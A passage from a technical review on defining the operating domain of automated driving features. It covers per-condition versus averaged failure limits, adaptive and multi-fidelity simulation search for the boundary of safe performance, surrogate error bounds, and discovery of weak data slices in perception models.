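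The case study was a feature that assists with lane changes, and its main result was a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed deployment in a broader ODD. The 55% therefore refers to how widely the feature can be used, not to how often it fails or how safe its lane changes are. The study's abstract gives neither a baseline nor a unit for scalability, so the figure can't be converted into extra kilometres or hours of driving.

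The size of the gain could depend heavily on whether it is measured in area or driving hours. In the motorway example, the best safe rectangle covers half the area of the true competence region, so following the sloping line would increase the area by 100%. But suppose that 30 of every 100 hours of driving are inside the rectangle, 60 are dry and above 95 km/h, and the other 10 are beyond the line. The same change would then increase the permitted hours from 30 to 90, or by 200%.

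### Average limits and limits for each condition

As the first section showed, a good average can hide a high failure rate in rain. The domain therefore depends on whether the developer applies the limit to the average or to every condition. Suppose that 95% of driving is dry, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and 5% is in heavy rain, with a failure rate of 8%. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 8\% = 0.875\%.$$

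The domain includes heavy rain if the 1% limit applies to the average, but not if it applies to each condition. The test results would be the same in both cases, yet the first domain allows driving in conditions that account for 46% of all failures.

An average limit also lets good results in one condition offset bad results in another. With the dry failure rate at 0.5%, heavy rain could have a failure rate of up to 10.5% before the average exceeded 1%. If engineers improved the dry rate to 0.1%, the tolerable rate in heavy rain would rise to 18.1%. Passengers who travel mostly in the rain would not benefit from the improvement and could end up with a worse system.

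Wiesbrock gives an example in which the unequal treatment would be unlawful as well as unsafe. A train's detection system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. It misses people with light skin at a hundredth of that rate and people with dark skin at twice that rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average is roughly at the limit, so the system would appear acceptable. Wiesbrock argues that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately. Developers can exclude heavy rain from a vehicle's domain, but they cannot exclude people with dark skin, so they have to fix the model.

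Limits for each condition also have a weakness, because the result depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. Merging heavy rain with drizzle may bring the combined rate below 1%. Dividing rain into many small classes leaves too few tests in each, so some classes will pass or fail by luck. Choosing the classes after seeing their results also biases the estimates, a problem covered in a later section. Developers have less freedom to influence the result if they fix the classes in advance and apply both limits, one to every class and a stricter one to the average.

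### How often each condition occurs

A region of conditions has no overall failure rate until somebody specifies a distribution of exposure, which is the share of driving that takes place in each part of the region. In the example above, the average failure rate reaches 1% when heavy rain makes up 6.7% of driving. Where heavy rain makes up 10%, the average is 1.25%, so the same vehicle with the same domain would exceed the limit.

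Wiesbrock includes this distribution in the description of the ODD. The model starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things and conditions that can occur, which divides all situations into classes, and then assigns each class a probability. There are too many combinations to write down a probability for each, so engineers specify how common each attribute is by itself and how the attributes depend on each other. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. The dependencies matter because some hazards tend to occur together, as lightning and storms do.

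With such a model, developers can reuse tests that they did not run in realistic proportions. Suppose they ran 1,000 dry scenarios with 5 failures and 1,000 in heavy rain with 80. The raw failure rate is 4.25%. Dry scenarios make up half of the tests but 95% of driving, so each one gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each scenario in heavy rain gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The weighted rate is

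$$\frac{5 \times 1.9 + 80 \times 0.1}{2000} = 0.875\%.$$

Developers can thus test rare and dangerous conditions heavily and still obtain a realistic average. But they have to recalculate the statistical confidence, because the weights change how much each test contributes. They also can't weight a class they never tested, so every class that occurs with more than negligible probability needs some tests.

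The distribution of exposure is itself an estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with this problem for groups of AI agents built on language models, but its approach carries over to driving. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, a statistical method that gives a range for the probability of each condition instead of a single value. If $m$ of $M$ logged drives took place in a given condition, the range runs from

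$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ sets how cautious the estimate is. With $s = 2$ and a log of 100 drives, 5 of them in heavy rain, the share of heavy rain is between 4.9% and 6.9%. The average failure rate is then between 0.87% and 1.01%, so this log can't settle whether the vehicle meets a 1% limit. With 10,000 drives and 500 in heavy rain, the range narrows to between 0.875% and 0.876%, which is clearly below the limit. A limit on heavy rain alone would not need the log at all, which is a good reason to prefer limits for each condition where the tests can support them.

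### Gaps, islands and missing conditions

Joining the acceptable parts can produce a region with gaps (excluded conditions surrounded by permitted ones) or islands (permitted conditions cut off from the rest). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to refine the limits of their parking system from simulation runs, and their published rules contain several oddities. For example, when the sun is above a certain angle, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, but another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h in light rain. Taken literally, the rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. If the second rule overrides the first, the car may drive at 40 or 60 km/h in those conditions but not at 50.

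Another pair of rules, for heavier rain at the higher speeds, permits driving when fog limits visibility to 2,615 metres or less but forbids it when the air is clearer. Fog is unlikely to help an object detector, so this probably reflects chance patterns in the simulation runs. Many conditions with visibility above 4,828 metres match no rule, so the default determines whether the car may drive in good weather. The decimal places are also suspicious, because few tests could distinguish a limit of 43.79 km/h from one of 43 or 45.

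An island is awkward on the road even if the test results behind it are correct. If the domain includes 40 and 60 km/h but not 50, a car speeding up from 40 to 60 would leave the domain on the way. Developers can delete the island and lose some service, or run more tests in the gap to find out whether the system really fails there. They can also restrict the shape of the region before fitting it, for example by requiring that heavier rain never raises the speed limit. This removes many accidental islands, but it would also remove a real one. Once the shape is settled, rounding each limit towards the safe side sacrifices little service.

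A condition missing from the attribute list is harder to notice, because it doesn't give the domain an odd shape. Suppose the developers of the motorway feature never recorded low sun. In dry weather, the feature fails in 4.1% of scenarios with low sun and 0.1% of the others. If 10% of the dry tests happened to have low sun, the measured failure rate for dry weather is 0.5%, comfortably within the limit. A commuter who drives west every evening might face low sun half the time, which would raise the failure rate to 2.1%. More tests with the same mix would only make the developers more confident in the 0.5%.

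## Searching simulated scenarios for the edge of safe performance

Most of the test results used to define a risk-based domain come from simulation, and realistic simulators are slow. In the *SimFusion* experiments (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a single scenario took from tens of seconds to several minutes to run. Developers therefore have to choose which scenarios to simulate.

When tests are spread evenly, most fall in cells that the performance boundary doesn't cross, where they help little in locating it. In the motorway feature's grid, the boundary crosses 11 of the 35 cells. If the developers make the cells a tenth as wide in both directions, the grid has 3,500 cells and the boundary crosses only 110, or 3%. Every extra attribute multiplies the number of cells, and six attributes with ten levels each give a million. At one minute per simulation, a million runs would take one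 computer almost two years.

Choosing each test based on earlier results requires fewer tests. Suppose the rain is always 3 mm/h, the motorway feature performs safely up to 109 km/h in that rain, and each test gives a clear pass or fail. The developers first test 95 km/h, the middle of the range from 60 to 130 km/h. The feature passes, so they test the middle of the upper half, and so on. After five tests, they know that the limit is between 108.1 and 110.3 km/h. Evenly spaced tests would need 31 runs for the same precision. In general, according to *Activized Learning* (2011), this kind of search needs $\log_2(m) + 1$ results to match what a learner that cannot choose its tests achieves with $m$.

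With two or more attributes, the boundary is a line or a surface, so developers can't find it just by halving an interval. They need a model that predicts where it probably lies.

### The adaptive loop

The search starts with an initial design, a small set of scenarios spread across the attribute space. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) lists several ways to choose it, including a grid, random draws and Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into intervals so that the tests cover every interval. The developers simulate these scenarios and fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of scenarios they haven't run. An acquisition rule then scores the untested scenarios by how useful a test would be. The developers simulate the scenario with the highest score, refit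 the surrogate and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every scenario it gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar results, and a kernel, like the one used earlier to draw regions around data, specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose the result is the smallest gap to another vehicle, and before any tests the surrogate expects a gap of 3 metres everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. One simulation at 100 km/h then gives a gap of 1 metre. If a scenario's correlation with that test is $\rho$, its new prediction and standard deviation are

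$$\mu = 3 + \rho(1 - 3), \qquad \sigma = 2\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

With a bell-shaped kernel 10 km/h wide, $\rho$ is 0.607 at 110 km/h, so the prediction there falls to 1.79 metres and the standard deviation to 1.59. At 130 km/h, $\rho$ is only 0.011, so both barely change. With many tests, the formulas use matrices, but the principle is the same.

Gaussian process regression, as in this example, predicts a number. If a test only gives pass or fail, developers can use Gaussian process classification, which uses an S-shaped function to convert the predicted number into a probability. The estimated boundary is where the probability of failure is one half.

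Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of the classification method in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*. They simulated a car with radar approaching the end of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last car in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees. A run failed if the cars collided. The researchers fitted classifiers to sets of 100 and 1,000 runs, keeping a tenth of each set for testing. One classifier based on 100 runs predicted all ten test results correctly, and another predicted nine.

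Ten test runs are weak evidence, and the distance between the estimated boundaries is more informative. The two boundaries estimated from 100 runs were up to 4.5 units apart, while those estimated from 1,000 runs were at most 1.25 units apart. The unit mixes km/h and degrees, so it has no simple physical meaning. The sampling was not adaptive. Batsch and colleagues noted that more data close to the true boundary would make the estimate more certain, and an acquisition rule is meant to supply such data.

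### Choosing the next test

Estimating the region where a function is above or below a threshold is called level-set estimation. A common acquisition rule for it is the straddle heuristic, which *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) attributes to Bryan and colleagues. With a multiplier of 1.96, the rule is

$$\text{score} = 1.96\,\sigma - |\mu - t|,$$

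where $\mu$ is the predicted result, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $t$ the threshold. The score is high where the prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold.

Suppose the vehicle has to keep a gap of at least 1 metre. For scenario A, the surrogate predicts a gap of 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score is 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. For scenario B, it predicts 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04. The developers simulate A. The prediction for B is more uncertain, but B will almost certainly pass, since the threshold is outside the 95% interval around its prediction. The result for A reduces the uncertainty around it, so the next test will probably be at another part of the suspected boundary.

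The multiplier determines how much the search explores. B would score higher than A if the multiplier were above 3.6. The method in the 2024 paper draws the multiplier at random before each test, so developers don't have to adjust it to the number of tests or candidate scenarios.

Concentrating tests near the boundary can also correct a dangerous overestimate of what is safe. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) compares two ways to learn the set of states from which a vehicle can safely take a bend, each with 30,000 samples. Uniform sampling produced a set that was too optimistic, while sampling along the boundary captured the set's true shape.

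In principle, the search can stop once every scenario with a positive score is within some tolerance of the estimated boundary. This relies on the surrogate's estimate of its uncertainty, which may be wrong. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, treat each test as representative of a small sphere around it and stop when the spheres fill a chosen share of the space. Many studies stop after a fixed number of runs, which does not show that the boundary is accurate.

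### Finding failures, estimating a rate or locating a boundary

The right tests for an adaptive search depend on its goal. A team that wants to find failures to fix should run scenarios that are likely to fail, and can stop when it has found enough failures. A team estimating a failure rate should concentrate on failures in common conditions, which for the motorway feature means the dry end of the boundary. A team mapping the operating domain also needs to test the wet end, and passes just inside the boundary are as useful as failures just outside it.

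*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses one acquisition rule to explore uncertain areas, another to refine the boundary, and a third to sample where the surrogate predicts likely failures. The paper evaluates the rules on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, using 90 tests each time.

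| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability | Space classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% | 97.95% |
| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% | 95.98% |
| Failure sampling | 70.7% | 21.7% | 96.04% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18.9% | 18.5% | 98.01% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% | 97.77% |

Failure sampling found the most failures, and using all three rules gave the best estimate of the failure probability. Exploration combined with boundary refinement narrowly gave the best map. The figures in the last column look better than they are, because only about 5% of the space fails, so a surrogate that predicted no failures would be right about 95% of the time. Boundary refinement alone did barely better than that. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration it can concentrate on one failure region and neglect the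 other.

They also tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The detector failed in 571 of 999 simulated approaches (57%), a high rate because the search targeted failures. After weighting each approach by its likelihood in normal operation, they estimated a failure probability of only 0.58%, or about six failures in 999 approaches drawn at random from normal operation.

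Targeted searches also work on commercial driving systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such searches found rare failures in an autonomous lorry system, while Monte Carlo testing, which draws scenarios at random, found none. Engineers can use these failures to improve the system, but the failures alone don't show where safe performance begins.

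### Combining cheap and expensive simulations

Developers often have a fast, crude simulator and a slow, realistic one. Multi-fidelity methods use both, choosing each scenario and the simulator to run it in.

*An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis of connected and automated vehicles* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) estimates the accident rate for a car that has to slow down when another vehicle cuts in ahead. The scenario has two parameters, the initial gap and the rate at which it changes, and 414,770 recorded cut-ins show how often each combination occurs. With one simulator, the paper's adaptive method needed 83 runs before 70% of repeated experiments came within 10% of the true rate. An earlier method based on importance sampling, which runs more tests in dangerous conditions and corrects for this with weights, needed 121 runs.

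They then added a coarse simulation, which needed less computation because it calculated the car's motion in longer time steps. Their surrogate models the fine simulation's result as the coarse result plus a correction, and the acquisition rule picks the run that most reduces uncertainty about the accident rate per unit of computation. The fine simulation alone needed 82 runs, while combining it with a coarse version that used steps of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds took as much computation as 38 to 42 fine runs. The 2-second version understated the accident rate by 25% when used alone, but adding it still halved the computation because the surrogate could learn the correction. The advantage disappeared with 5-second steps, which overstated the accident rate by 217% and added a false region of accidents. Both the fine and coarse simulations used a simple formula for following another car, so the study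 doesn't show how much computation the method would save on a learned driving system.

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at the driverless taxi company Waymo applied the idea to recorded traffic in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. They tested their method, BAMS, on 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations in which a planner controlled the vehicle. They measured the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changed course, and set the threshold so that 1% of the stretches counted as near-accidents. A full evaluation used all 32 continuations, and one that required less computation used five.

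Each method could use the equivalent of 50 full evaluations, 20 on random stretches and 30 on stretches it selected. Sinha and colleagues then used the resulting scores to draw a sample for full evaluation that was five times as large as the number of near-accidents in the data.

| Method | Near-accidents found | Relative variance of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51.1% | 0.009 |
| BAMS without cheap evaluations | 38.8% | 0.010 |
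| Surrogate with both kinds of evaluation, chosen at random | 46.0% | 0.014 |
| Surrogate with full evaluations, chosen at random | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| Importance sampling with a model of difficulty | 5.1% | 0.054 |
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 0.135 |

BAMS found about ten times as many near-accidents as Monte Carlo, but most of this gain came from the surrogate. Even with randomly chosen evaluations, the surrogate found 46.0%, and adaptive selection added only five percentage points. Adaptive selection made more difference to the precision of the estimated rate, especially without the evaluations that take little compute.

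BAMS would be hard to use for defining an operating domain because it searches a 12-dimensional space that a neural network learned from images of each traffic scene, and these dimensions don't correspond to conditions such as rain or speed. A boundary in that space could help a team choose its next tests, but the team couldn't write it down as an ODD.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that a surrogate for a whole driving system is difficult to build because the system's behaviour depends on perception, planning, control and traffic all at once. Their method, SimFusion, instead runs a sample of scenarios in both a low-compute and a high-compute simulator and trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree on pass or fail. The search then uses the low-compute simulator where the classifier predicts agreement and the high-compute one elsewhere. With two driving systems and three scenarios,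 SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search using only the high-compute simulator, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate. It also needed 31% fewer high-compute simulations than the search using only that simulator.

These results concern finding failures, and the methods could save less computation when searching for the boundary of safe performance. Two simulators are most likely to give different results for scenarios that only just pass or fail, so a search along the boundary would often need the high-fidelity one. In the cut-in study, the adaptive method placed most of its high-fidelity runs near that boundary. The high-fidelity simulator may itself not match real roads.

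### What an error bound guarantees

A surrogate can be wrong, so a developer who uses one to draw a domain needs to know by how much. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, trained a small neural network to predict how close a vehicle comes to other road users. They then ran $K$ random scenarios and took the largest difference between the predicted and simulated gaps as an error margin, $\lambda$. If

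$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right),$$

then with confidence $1 - \eta$, the surrogate's error is larger than $\lambda$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of scenarios. For 99.9% confidence and a share of 1%, the formula requires 1,582 runs. The reasoning resembles that for the 299 tests without a failure in the previous section: if larger errors were common, so many random runs would almost certainly have included one.

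Li and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.1 metres. If the predicted gap minus the error margin $\lambda$ is at least that large for every combination of parameters, then at least 99% of scenarios are safe, with 99.9% confidence. A driving system called LAV passed this test in three of ten cases. Failing the test doesn't mean the system is dangerous. In one emergency-braking case, the scenario that failed the test had a predicted gap of 5.49 metres, but the error margin was 6.87 metres. The same system might have passed with a more accurate surrogate.

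A single strange run can inflate the margin. In one case where the vehicle follows a pedestrian, LAV stopped in the middle of the road for no reason once in 3,000 runs, and the margin was 13.44 metres. Li and colleagues discarded that run and retrained the surrogate, which reduced the margin to 0.71 metres, but the guarantee then covers only runs in which LAV doesn't stop at random.

The guarantee's limits matter more for defining a domain than for reaching a single overall verdict. The 1% applies to scenarios drawn in the same way as the test runs, so the share of exceptions could be much higher on a road with more rain. The guarantee also doesn't show where the exceptions are. Li and colleagues divide a two-parameter space into 400 equal cells, each containing 0.25% of scenarios if the draws are uniform. The permitted 1% could fill four cells, and the surrogate could be badly wrong throughout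 them. The formula also treats the surrogate as fixed, so the margin has to be calculated from runs that weren't used to train the surrogate.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start with a region that a simplified model predicts is safe and use the straddle rule to search it for failures. They then draw new tests from a mixture of the whole region and the failures a surrogate predicts, and weight the results to obtain an upper limit on the region's failure probability. A poor surrogate makes the limit looser but doesn't invalidate it, because some tests still come from the whole region. In an example with adaptive cruise control, the gap between this limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, rather than to its square root as with ordinary random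 testing. The limit applies only to the average failure probability over the region.

### Where the search breaks down

Gaussian processes work best when results change gradually, but driving systems can change behaviour abruptly. For example, a small change in the radar's field of view could make the car miss the traffic jam in the bend, turning a comfortable stop into a collision. A smooth surrogate would replace this jump with a slope and could put the boundary in the wrong place. Moss and colleagues chose a kernel that allows more variation between neighbouring points. With this kernel, each test gives less information about nearby points, so the search needs more tests.

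Simulation results can also be noisy. For *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran the same scenario five times in the simulator CARLA, with the same setting for random traffic, and got two different outcomes. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. The researchers therefore estimated boundaries as probabilities. In one test, driving systems drove between two parked cars at 12 gap widths, with three runs at each. The system TFv6 was estimated to pass without contact at least half the time when the gap was 2.84 metres or wider (95% interval 2.59 to 3.14 metres).

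A 50% success rate is far too low a standard for an ODD, and a stricter one needs many more runs. Suppose the motorway feature fails in 0.9% of scenarios at some combination of rain and speed. To distinguish this from the 1% limit with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 38,000 scenarios at that combination alone. An adaptive search makes this harder because it mostly tests conditions where the failure rate is closest to the limit. A surrogate helps by pooling results from neighbouring conditions, and a continuous measure such as the smallest gap gives more information per run than pass or fail. The developers can also reasonably exclude the conditions that remain uncertain from the domain instead of locating the exact boundary.

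A missing attribute, like low sun in the previous section, can also shift the boundary. Bulat and colleagues found that the driving system SimLingo could pass through a 2.44-metre gap between street barriers and a vending machine, but needed 3.38 metres between parked cars. A surrogate given only the gap's width would treat this difference as noise. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that cost-aware adaptive methods assume somebody has already chosen the scenario's parameters.

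Adding more parameters is not a simple remedy, because a grid grows rapidly with each one, and a surrogate avoids that growth only if most of the parameters matter little or have simple effects. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research with people who test driving systems in industry, practitioners named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation of methods that estimate failure probabilities. Sinha and colleagues had to compress 512 dimensions to 12 before their Gaussian process was practical.

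Small islands of failure inside a safe region are the most serious danger for a domain, because the search may never test them. An initial set of 20 random tests has a 98% chance of missing an island that covers 0.1% of the space. The surrogate then predicts safe results there, and a rule that favours the known boundary selects tests elsewhere. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) makes the scenarios in a search repel each other, so that they spread across several regions of failure. Dietrich and colleagues choose some tests at random during the search. Neither method can guarantee finding a small island with few tests, since even 1,000 random tests would have a 37% chance of missing one that covers 0.1% of the space.

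## Finding groups of failures that no listed condition describes

Grids, decision trees and adaptive searches work only with conditions that the developers chose. If nobody listed low sun, none of these methods will draw a boundary around it. Slice discovery aims to find weak slices that nobody thought to define, by starting with the inputs on which a model failed and looking for something they share. A slice is a coherent group of inputs on which developers measure performance separately, such as cars in low sun or pedestrians behind parked vans.

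### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, defined the task for classifiers, which give each input a single label. They assume that the data contain several coherent groups, each matching a concept that an expert would recognise, but that nobody has labelled these groups. A group $S_j$ is a weakness if the model's accuracy inside it is lower than its accuracy outside by more than a chosen margin $\varepsilon$:

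$$\text{accuracy}(S_j) < \text{accuracy}(\text{not } S_j) - \varepsilon.$$

In their experiments with trained models, the margin was 10 percentage points. A discovery method receives the model and a labelled data set, and returns groups of its own. It succeeds if, for every true group $S_u$, at least one returned group $\psi_v$ satisfies

$$P(S_u \mid \psi_v) > \beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, for example, more than 80% of the images in the returned group must belong to the true one.

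This test checks precision but not completeness. A method passes even if it returns only ten of the 1,000 low-sun failures in a data set. Ten images may be enough for a person to notice the low sun, but they don't show how low it has to be before the model fails. Slice discovery can suggest a new attribute, but the developers still have to test the model to find the performance boundary along it.

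### Embedding, clustering and describing

Domino first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, which also gives the words "snowy street" an embedding close to those of pictures of snowy streets.

The second step is clustering. Clustering by appearance alone would mix failures with successes, so Domino also uses each image's true label $y$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$. It measures how well an image with embedding $z$ fits cluster $j$ by

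$$P(j)\,P(z \mid j)\,\bigl[P(y \mid j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid j)\bigr]^{\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. If $\gamma$ is large, it groups images with the same kind of error even if they look different. The model then performs worse on the resulting clusters, but they are harder to interpret.

To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases and returns the closest match to the result. For a cluster of missed stop signs in snow, the subtraction should remove what all stop signs have in common and leave the part that represents snow.

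Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, its top description of a slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. These results were good for 2022, but Domino missed most of the weak slices, and none of the data came from driving.

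In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each image to its nearest neighbours, then choose a set of images with large errors and many links to each other. On a public benchmark of 886 settings, 47% to 61% of their method's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the true slice, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. The method needs only the size of the error on each image, so it also works for object detectors.

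Yu and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv7, a widely used detector, with driving scenes from the public data set BDD100K. Average precision, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall but 53.8% in the slice they found. For traffic lights, it was 69.2% overall and 57.3% in the slice. The sampled images from both slices were all taken at night. This result is reassuring about the method but adds no new attribute to the list, because SAE's definition of an ODD already mentions time of day.

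### Many objects in one image

A detector can find six cars in an image and miss a seventh, and an embedding of the whole image can't show which one it missed. The detector can also make other kinds of errors, such as reporting an object that isn't there or drawing an object's box in the wrong place.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each detection separately, along with a surrounding region twice its size, and clusters the misses and false detections. The surroundings can explain an error. In one image, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar. For a car detector, the method found 13 slices, including one with many motorcycles in which only 12% of the reported cars were real.

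Six engineers who work on driver assistance tried the tool on everyday photographs. One suspected that snow caused failures and searched for it. The resulting slice had 5 false detections and 8 misses, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, which implies 3 correct detections. The tool adds a correct detection to a slice only if it closely resembles one of the failures, so it may have left out many snowy cars that the detector found easily. The engineers also noticed that some "errors" were mistakes in the labels. Some of the automatic explanations were wrong too. According to one, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but it had more probably found only part of the dog.

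*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with possible explanations for failures instead of clusters. A language model lists likely difficulties, and descriptions of the images provide more explanations. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each explanation. The method keeps an explanation if errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, street scenes and faces, 73% of its ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. It did better on misses (79%) than on false detections (64%).

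Real failures are probably harder to sort than those in this benchmark. Three experts defined its slices, and the researchers replaced every prediction outside them with the correct answer, which removed all unrelated errors. Explanations from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% when used alone, while those from the images scored 21%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from difficulties that an experienced engineer might have guessed, and unexpected ones remain hard to find.

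### Starting from labels or generated scenes

Another way to get slices with clear descriptions is to label the images first and then search for combinations of labels on which the model performs poorly. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. Even 20 attributes with four values each give 72,960 combinations of three. HiBug2 drops any combination that matches fewer than ten images, along with every narrower version of it, since adding a label can't increase the number of matches. This made the search 510 times faster than a naive one.

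Slices can be readable without being useful. When Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 on their benchmark, it returned 3,666 slices, and 36% of them matched a weakness that the experts had defined. Their own method returned 102 slices, and 74% of them matched. A search through thousands of combinations will also find some where the model looks weak by chance, a problem covered in a later section.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, restrict the labels to dimensions that safety experts have listed, for instance in an ODD. Their method can't find an unlisted condition, but it can find unexpected combinations of listed ones. They use CLIP to label each pedestrian's age, clothing and other properties, and then correct for CLIP's mistakes. If $a$ is the share of "yes" labels that are right,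 $b$ the share of "no" labels that are right, and $e_{\text{yes}}$ and $e_{\text{no}}$ are the miss rates in the two labelled groups, the estimated miss rate for people who really have the property is

$$e = \frac{b\,e_{\text{yes}} - (1-a)\,e_{\text{no}}}{a + b - 1}.$$

Suppose 80% of the labels of each kind are correct, and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians labelled "dark clothing" and 8% of the others. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is (0.8 × 20% − 0.2 × 8%) / 0.6 = 24%, so the uncorrected 20% understates the weakness. The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but the researchers found that this is not always true.

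On one set of street scenes, the corrected miss rate was 10.5% for adults with dark skin and about 1.5% for all pedestrians. The only remedy is to fix the model, as with the train detection system described earlier.

On BDD100K, the detector missed an estimated 22% of partly hidden pedestrians in sharp images, compared with 5.7% of all pedestrians. Hidden pedestrians are plausibly harder to detect, but sharpness is unlikely to hurt a detector, and all five of the weakest slices on this data set included the label "not blurry". This pattern may be an artefact of poor labels. Only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were right, so the correction for label errors divides by 0.19 (0.48 + 0.71 − 1), which magnifies any difference between the two groups about fivefold.

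*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) tests detectors on generated images, because recorded images can't cover every combination of conditions. SCROD uses a series of image generators to control a car's type, colour, angle, size and background. In one foggy street scene, a detector called FCOS labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 generated versions. When the researchers turned the car by 10 degrees, FCOS recognised it in all 16. A table of failure rates by weather and road type wouldn't reveal a weakness this narrow.

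SCROD handles only one car per scene. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) describes tests on 1,200 generated scenes in which the position, type and colour of every car were controlled. A detector that led on standard measures did worse than two others on the weaknesses found in scenes with two cars. A detector with a better overall score can therefore have more severe weaknesses.

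### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Somebody has to work out what the images in a slice have in common, and their conclusion can be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The students looked at failures of a network that recognises objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 slices and wrote down, for each one, the kind of image on which the network seemed to do badly.

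Some of the slices came from Domino and some from another algorithm, PlaneSpot. The rest were random selections of images that the network had got wrong, used as a baseline. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, whether or not the network had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

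| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Even with Domino, about one description in four was wrong, and a developer who acted on a wrong description would have restricted the domain or collected new data for no benefit.

Descriptions that matched most of a slice's images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms pick out the failures within a group and leave out its successes. For example, suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 stop signs in snow. A slice showing 20 of those misses would make it look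 as if the detector usually fails in snow, although its miss rate there is only 5%. Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of the slices from the two algorithms, at least one student described a different group from the others.

The study is small, and engineers who know their own system might do better than students. But engineers can check any discovered slice the same way the study did, by writing down its description, collecting new examples that match it, and measuring their failure rate. Finding no weak slices would be poor evidence that none exist, because no method can discover a failure that the data don't contain. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

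### What developers can do with a slice

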